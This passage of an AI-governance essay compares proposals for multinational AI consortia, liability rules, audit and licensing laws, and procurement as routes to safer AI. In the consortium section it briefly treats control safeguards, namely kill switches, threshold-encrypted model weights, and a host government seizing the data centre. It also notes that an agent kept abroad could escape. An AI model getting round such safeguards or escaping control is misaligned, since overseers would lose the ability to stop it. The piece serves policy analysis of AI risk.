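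He also thought the work would divide naturally among many laboratories, because they were good at different techniques it needed. A joint programme could therefore resemble the International Space Station, to which each partner contributes parts, more than the Manhattan Project. The station's Russian and American sections depend on each other, and the partners kept running it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But they never admitted China, which built its own station. A capable rival left out of an AI consortium might likewise build its own AI.

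Dalrymple wanted laboratories to commit by 2028 to investing more in the architecture. The commitments had to be collective because, as Turan and colleagues explain, a laboratory that didn't want to bear the cost of verification could take a riskier path. Dalrymple wanted the consortium by 2029 so that people who favour fast progress wouldn't see it as a slowdown. Segerie later called international coordination a bigger bottleneck than he had thought. He added that politicians weren't seriously considering a joint AI project of this kind and that other plans faced the same problem.

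### Who builds, and who has to stop

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry and many colleagues, including Segerie and Bengio, sets out a plan for countries other than the United States and China. The paper, published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, calls these countries "bridge powers". They have researchers, data and computing power, but none can afford to stay at the frontier alone.

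Others take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead models its project on Intelsat, which states founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially any economically useful task more cheaply than people.

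*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one body the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear energy under an international authority.

| Design | Members | Control | Security | What it would build | Development outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford blueprint | Bridge powers | Member states oversee managers with day-to-day freedom | Members would settle the details | General models at or near the frontier | Allowed |
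| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Member states, with two expert boards advising | In-house teams for sensitive work | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and its applications | Allowed |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, including the United States; others can buy in | Votes by investment, 52 per cent of them American | Encrypted models in several parts, and kill switches | AGI, then superintelligence | Members ban frontier training; other states lose AI trade if they continue |
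| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Member states, under a treaty | A guarded site cut off from the internet | Narrow scientific tools, then general AI if it is safe enough | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Baruch Plan | All states | An authority, with no veto over punishments | Inspectors, and plants in many countries | Nuclear fuel and power | Banned for work that could lead to a bomb |

### One more competitor

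Abecassis and colleagues are mainly concerned with sovereignty. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 and the EU 5. A country that relies on foreign AI could lose access to it, and one that avoids foreign AI could fall behind. The bridge powers might catch up by pooling their resources. Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the cost of a leading training run could rise from about half a billion dollars in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, so the partners would also have to find more efficient methods.

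The blueprint calls for responsible development, but it also calls for the partnership to strengthen its members' economies and armies, and it doesn't propose stopping anyone else's projects. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage asks how far a joint project would merge existing efforts and how far it would just add another. The two could affect risk very differently. Take the earlier example of ten developers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and suppose a careful consortium has a 2 per cent chance.

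| Consortium's effect on the ten developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No consortium | 40 per cent |
| It becomes an eleventh developer | 41 per cent |
| It replaces five of them | 24 per cent |
| It replaces all ten | 2 per cent |

A consortium that is safer than every existing developer can still make the world slightly more dangerous if no other developer stops. Its methods might make the others safer, but competition from it might also make them rush.

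*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a similar objection. Its author thinks politicians might accept a version that creates a new laboratory, but that this laboratory would probably remain two or three generations behind and do little for safety. The author thinks a pause and a merger of the leading companies would do much more, but expects their chief executives' egos to prevent it. Even Mistral, a French company that trails the leaders, would resist joining, in the author's view. The post recommends binding red lines first and then an international inspectorate, because the author thinks AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research.

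That premise may be too pessimistic about the companies. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other leading companies were willing. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he answered "I think so" and said he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI approached. But the question assumed that the other companies had already agreed, and the main difficulty is getting that agreement.

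A non-exclusive consortium could still help bring about restraint. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to give its members more influence over international rules, which members could use to demand limits on general agents. Forethought suggests that countries essential to the chip supply chain could also threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States. A joint institution could arrange for researchers to test existing frontier models instead of building its own, as in a version Chatham House describes.

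### A monopoly

If governments forbid outside development, the consortium can take its time. *Taking control* (2023) argues that a global cap on computing would let MAGIC study how to control advanced AI without being drawn into a race. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC begin with systems about as capable as existing ones and prove them safe. If MAGIC couldn't prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

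Exclusive rights can also make inspection easier. American officials and scientists made this argument about nuclear energy in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, on which Baruch based his plan. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant outside the authority would then be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what its owner intended, as they would if states could lawfully own one. Similarly, inspectors who found a large training run outside MAGIC wouldn't need to ask what the model was for.

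Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto and objected to foreign control of its industry. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

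Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own project while the United States still had the bomb. China would face a similar risk if it stopped its frontier projects and joined a consortium while American companies kept better models. A halt that applies to both leaders at once, followed by joint development, is therefore more promising. Scher and colleagues suggest this order by making a monitored joint project one possible condition for lifting their proposed restrictions. China would still be behind when the halt began, but it wouldn't have to stop before American companies did.

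Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees two difficulties with that condition. A successful project could become powerful compared with any single member, so governments may be reluctant to create it. If the restrictions can't end until a particular state joins, that state also gains considerable influence over how long they last. In extraordinary circumstances, Finke would let members leave an agreement on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. If there is a joint project, a departing member would also take with it whatever its scientists had learned.

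The fear of concentrated power applies strongly to such a project, and the host state is an obvious candidate to abuse that power. Forethought's voting rules are meant to limit this danger. The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the other members could block the United States on these decisions but never overrule it.

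Half of the computing power would be on American territory, so the plan also divides physical control. Leaders of all the founding states could use kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would take six of them. In a simpler case with two keyholders, the secret key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member would know one other point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but any two points determine the line and therefore the key. A more complicated curve can require six points.

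The lock protects the model best while nobody is using it. The model must be unlocked to run on the chips, so a government that seized the data centre might be able to copy it unless the hardware also protects it during use. That government might also disconnect the kill switches. These safeguards would make a takeover harder and more visible, but the other members would still need some way to respond.

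### A consortium for verified bounded AI

A consortium that built only verified bounded AI, such as grid controllers and the proof tools needed to certify them, would avoid much of the danger of a monopoly, because seizing a grid controller wouldn't give anyone control of the world. Outsiders could build the same kinds of tools without breaking any rule. The consortium could also admit rivals more easily. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that wide membership would weaken MAGIC's security, but a stolen controller is far less dangerous than a stolen general agent.

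In their European plan, Petropoulos and colleagues already include AI designs with mathematical guarantees among the foundational programmes, and they name ARIA's Safeguarded AI as an example of a suitable project. They would reserve at least a quarter of the institution's resources for foundational research, about €7.5 billion over three years at the lower budget. That money would also have to cover other research, but the total is around a hundred times the $74 million that Segerie reports for Dalrymple's programme.

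Still, the consortium would depend heavily on limits on general agents because, as Hausenloy and colleagues note, systems like the Open Agency Architecture can't compete with opaque models that use more computing power. Those limits wouldn't have to give the consortium a monopoly, since governments could ban it and everyone else from building unverified general agents.

The body that enforces the rule should be separate from the one that develops the AI. *Taking control* proposes that MAGIC both develop advanced AI and prevent others from doing so illegally, which would give it a reason to judge its rivals harshly. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) divides the work between a joint facility that trains frontier models and an inspectorate that supervises their release. The same division would suit a consortium for bounded AI, because the inspectors would have no product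 of their own to protect.

The consortium would also have to be careful about what it published. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that research on safer designs might find ways to get the same ability from smaller opaque models. Applying those methods to the largest models could make them much more capable. Kolly and Segerie think it would take a very capable AI to write Dalrymple's full world model, so the most ambitious work might not stay bounded. Modeling a single power grid should take a much less capable AI.

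The main weakness of a bounded consortium is that it offers less to the leading powers. A vote on how to verify grid controllers would hardly make up for losing a chance to win the race to AGI, so the United States and China would need another reason to stop, such as fear of what either of them might build. But they could begin the joint work without a treaty, because modelling a power grid together doesn't require anyone to give up a general agent. If they later agreed to a halt, their engineers would already have practiced settling disputes about world models and checking one another's proofs.

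## Can liability, licensing and procurement do the work of a treaty?

Governments that can't agree on a halt or a joint project can still act on their own. They can make companies pay for the harm their AI does, require audits or permits, and refuse to buy software that comes without a guarantee. If these measures made verified systems more profitable, companies might switch to them without an international ban.

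### Who pays when AI does harm?

Under fault-based liability, victims get compensation only if they can show that the company was careless. This is California's general rule, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a state AI bill. Under strict liability, the company must compensate victims even if it was careful. The law applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

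Suppose an ordinary AI controller for a power grid has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $2 billion. Verification would cost the developer $10 million a year and cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. Under strict liability, verification would reduce the developer's expected damages from $20 million a year to $2 million, more than paying for itself. If victims had to prove fault and succeeded only a third of the time, verification would save the developer $6 million a year in damages, so skipping it would be cheaper.

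A court could decide that a developer was careless to skip verification. But if no competitor verifies its controllers either, the developer can argue that ordinary care doesn't include a mathematical proof. Victims might not do much better by claiming that the controller is a defective product, because an influential 1998 guide for American judges recommended weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness. *How Should AI Liability Work* points out that this is more like a test of fault than strict liability.

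Aguirre would reserve strict liability for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A victim could collect full damages from any of the companies responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes. Several safe harbours would return developers to fault-based liability. Developers could qualify, for instance, by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it used little computing. They could also guarantee that the system is safe, secure and controllable, if a government agency or an accredited auditor accepted their evidence.

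The last safe harbour would reward formal verification directly, but the others would usually be easier to claim. The developer of a grid controller would only have to show that the controller is narrow, not prove that it is safe. So Aguirre's rule would push companies towards bounded AI more strongly than towards verified AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from an organisation that Aguirre helped to found. The bill would make developers strictly liable if a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations caused a catastrophe, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers who published a model's weights would stay liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe, even if someone else had modified the model. The bill excludes narrow tools, but the summary includes no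 safe harbour for verified general systems.

It is defensible to hold developers strictly liable without a safe harbour for certified systems. When a certified system causes harm because its world model is wrong, strict liability leaves the loss with the developer, who can do the most to improve the model. A safe harbour would move much of that loss to the victims. Even without one, developers would have a reason to verify their systems, because fewer accidents would mean fewer payments.

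California considered a much more generous safe harbour. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected developers from claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified their system, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity gives people less reason to be careful and makes victims bear the loss. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

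Europe has gone further towards strict liability. European manufacturers already had to pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive now counts software as a product, according to the European Parliament's summary. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*). Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) adds that it covers AI and software updates, makes companies disclose evidence, and lets courts presume a defect in some circumstances. Victims will therefore have a better chance of winning a case about a system whose workings they can't see.

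The directive compensates only natural persons, so a company that lost a week's production in a blackout would have to rely on other laws. It also gives no special credit for a proof. A developer could use a certificate as evidence that its controller met the specification, but the victim could reply that the defect was in the specification. The water utility that limited the weight of chlorine but forgot to limit its concentration would have trouble rebutting that argument.

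### Losses that no company can pay

Liability works in the grid example because the developer can pay for the accident. Let C be the yearly cost of verification, d the amount by which it reduces the yearly chance of an accident, L the loss, and W the most that the company can pay. Even under strict liability, verification saves the company money only if

C < d × min(L, W).

Suppose a company builds a general agent with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. For $1 billion a year, it could reduce the chance to 0.01 per cent. The public's expected losses would fall by $9 billion a year, nine times the cost. But if the company can pay at most $100 billion in damages, its own expected payments would fall by only $90 million a year, less than a tenth of the cost. Even a company that could pay $1 trillion would save only $900 million a year, so it would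 do better financially to take the risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the company would pay no damages at all, because nobody would be left to sue.

Japan's nuclear industry shows that this is a practical problem. Japanese law made nuclear plant operators strictly liable for accidents, without limit. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, nevertheless failed to protect it against a large tsunami. After the 2011 disaster, the company couldn't pay the costs alone, and the government rescued it and took control. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but the Future of Life Institute itself warns that a single failure of frontier AI could do more harm than any insurer could cover.

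Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts make up the difference by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the company with $100 billion would leave $9.9 trillion of the catastrophe's damages unpaid, or an expected $9.9 billion a year. If the same flaws caused a small accident once every ten years on average, a court would have to add $99 billion in punitive damages each time. Few judges would bankrupt a company over a minor accident, and some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first.

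Aguirre favours liability as an early step because legislators can clarify who is liable long before a new regulator is ready, though he doesn't expect it to prevent large disasters. He would also let judges order a dangerous project to stop.

### What the licensing and audit laws require

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. The White House accord is voluntary, but the following laws bind companies or set up official standards for auditors.

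| Law | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety information, report incidents and file a disclosure statement with a new state office |
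| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| California SB 813 | The state must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 | The state will designate expert auditors, but developers don't have to use them |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence |

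Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the EU, California and New York rules as mainly requiring developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois was the first American state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework.

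None of these laws rewards formal verification. California's "independent verification organizations" are auditors, and a developer who proves a system safe gets no advantage over one who only tests it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a tier of advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. Safety proofs would have been an obvious fit for that tier, but the final law doesn't include the tier.

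These laws also don't create a full licence, because no official can refuse in advance to let a company train a model that seems too dangerous. From 2027 a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day. Fines for more serious violations can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The law covers only companies with revenues above $500 million, so the largest fine is less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. New York has the same upper limits, according to BillTrack50, though IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that they were originally ten times higher. A company won't spend $10 million a year on proofs to avoid fines of this size.

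Legislators could change this without inventing a new kind of rule. Since 2011 the main international standard for aircraft software has let manufacturers submit formal proofs in place of some tests. An AI regulator could do the same for controllers, or give certified systems a faster review. The Illinois law already requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so if a standards body published good rules for world models and certificates, developers would at least have to say what they had done about them.

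### What can governments achieve as customers?

A government can also demand proofs for the software it buys, without telling anyone else what to build. The United States tried this in the 1980s. Its Orange Book, a set of security standards for computers, reserved the highest grade for systems with a formally verified design. Only a few products earned that grade. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the decade developing one such system, then cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few customers.

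The Pentagon had similar trouble with Ada, a programming language designed to prevent common mistakes. It began requiring Ada for much of its new software in the 1980s, but allowed many exceptions and dropped the requirement in 1997. Ada is still used in aircraft and trains, but most commercial programmers never adopted it.

Other government purchases did change markets. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies produced, largely for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen from $50 to a little over $2, and private customers were buying most of the output. In 1993 President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers that met the new Energy Star standard for saving power when idle. Within a few years, most new computers met it.

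Private customers wanted cheaper circuits anyway, and a sleep mode added almost nothing to the price of a computer. A verified operating system in 1990 was expensive, had fewer features, and offered protection that few private customers thought they needed. AI now does much of the work of finding proofs, so a procurement rule for verified software has a better chance than the Orange Book did.

Recent American policy has mostly relied on advice. In 2024 the White House's cybersecurity office urged companies to use memory-safe programming languages, which prevent many of the errors attackers exploit, and also recommended formal methods. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the FBI asked companies that make software for critical infrastructure to publish, by the start of 2026, their plans for removing memory errors. Neither request was a condition of government contracts.

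A binding rule could start with water, since most Americans get theirs from public utilities. If the federal government subsidized only verified gateways, suppliers would have thousands of potential customers. This would support verified AI where it is already strongest, but it would do little to discourage unverified general agents, whose developers sell mainly to private customers. Some governments also want those agents for their armies and intelligence services, and their orders would encourage the development of such agents.

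### Projects beyond the reach of domestic law

Domestic rules could therefore make verified controllers more common and ordinary companies more careful. To replace a treaty, they would also have to stop dangerous projects in other countries and inside governments.

A company can't always avoid a law by moving abroad. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, as IRMI explains, so a developer that moves abroad but keeps its New York customers must still comply. The law doesn't cover a developer that trains an agent abroad and keeps it for its own use, though that agent could still escape or be stolen.

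Some countries would gain by hosting such a developer. If the general agent causes $10 billion a year in expected harm, a country that would suffer 1 per cent of the damage loses $100 million a year on average. If the company pays that country $500 million a year in taxes, strict rules look like a bad deal for it, although the world as a whole loses far more than the country gains. Every government has some reason to be more lenient than is good for everyone, and a treaty could remove that reason by binding them all at once.

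Competition with other countries can also weaken rules at home. Amodei and others worry that strict American rules would help China. IAPP reports that a White House order is meant to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. American law can still reach the companies that lead the field today. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, slowing those companies would slow Chinese developers too, though probably not for the years needed to put many defences in place.

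State-run projects are the hardest to control through liability, licensing and procurement. The Illinois General Assembly's law covers only nongovernmental organisations and individuals, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems. A military laboratory that trains an agent for its own use has no customers to lose, and a foreign court could hardly make it pay damages. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that governments might run the most dangerous projects, and liability and procurement would do almost nothing to restrain those.

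### How domestic rules travel

Rules in a large market can change what companies do far beyond its borders. When the EU required phones to have a common charging socket by the end of 2024, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide, because making a separate European model wasn't worth the trouble. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard for the United States, because their frontier AI laws are so similar and developers operate so widely.

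Rules about training should spread especially well, since training a separate frontier model for each market costs too much. Rules about release spread less reliably, because a company can stay out of the market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Developers are more likely to comply if verification is cheap compared with the sales they would lose, which is another reason to make proofs cheaper.

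Domestic rules can also lead to a treaty. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported international limits in 1986, when it faced possible further rules at home. It wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, and it could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol the following year. Verified AI could play the same role as those substitutes if companies that had already paid for certificates demanded that their foreign rivals pay for them too. But the American ban couldn't save the ozone layer by itself, because CFCs from any country did the same damage.

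The new state laws could also train people and set standards that a treaty would need. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that audits start in 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Some auditors could later become international inspectors. California's working groups must include engineers from competing companies, who will have to agree on what counts as a good assessment. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and its officials can pass the reports to the federal government. The incident channel between the United States and China will depend on reports like these.

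This preparation may be slow. The United States banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, which put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors who could still pay bribes. The other main exporting countries took 20 years to sign a convention with the same rule. If an AI safety agreement took as long, it would arrive in the 2040s. Governments that expect dangerous agents before then would have to begin negotiating while the first auditors are still learning their job.
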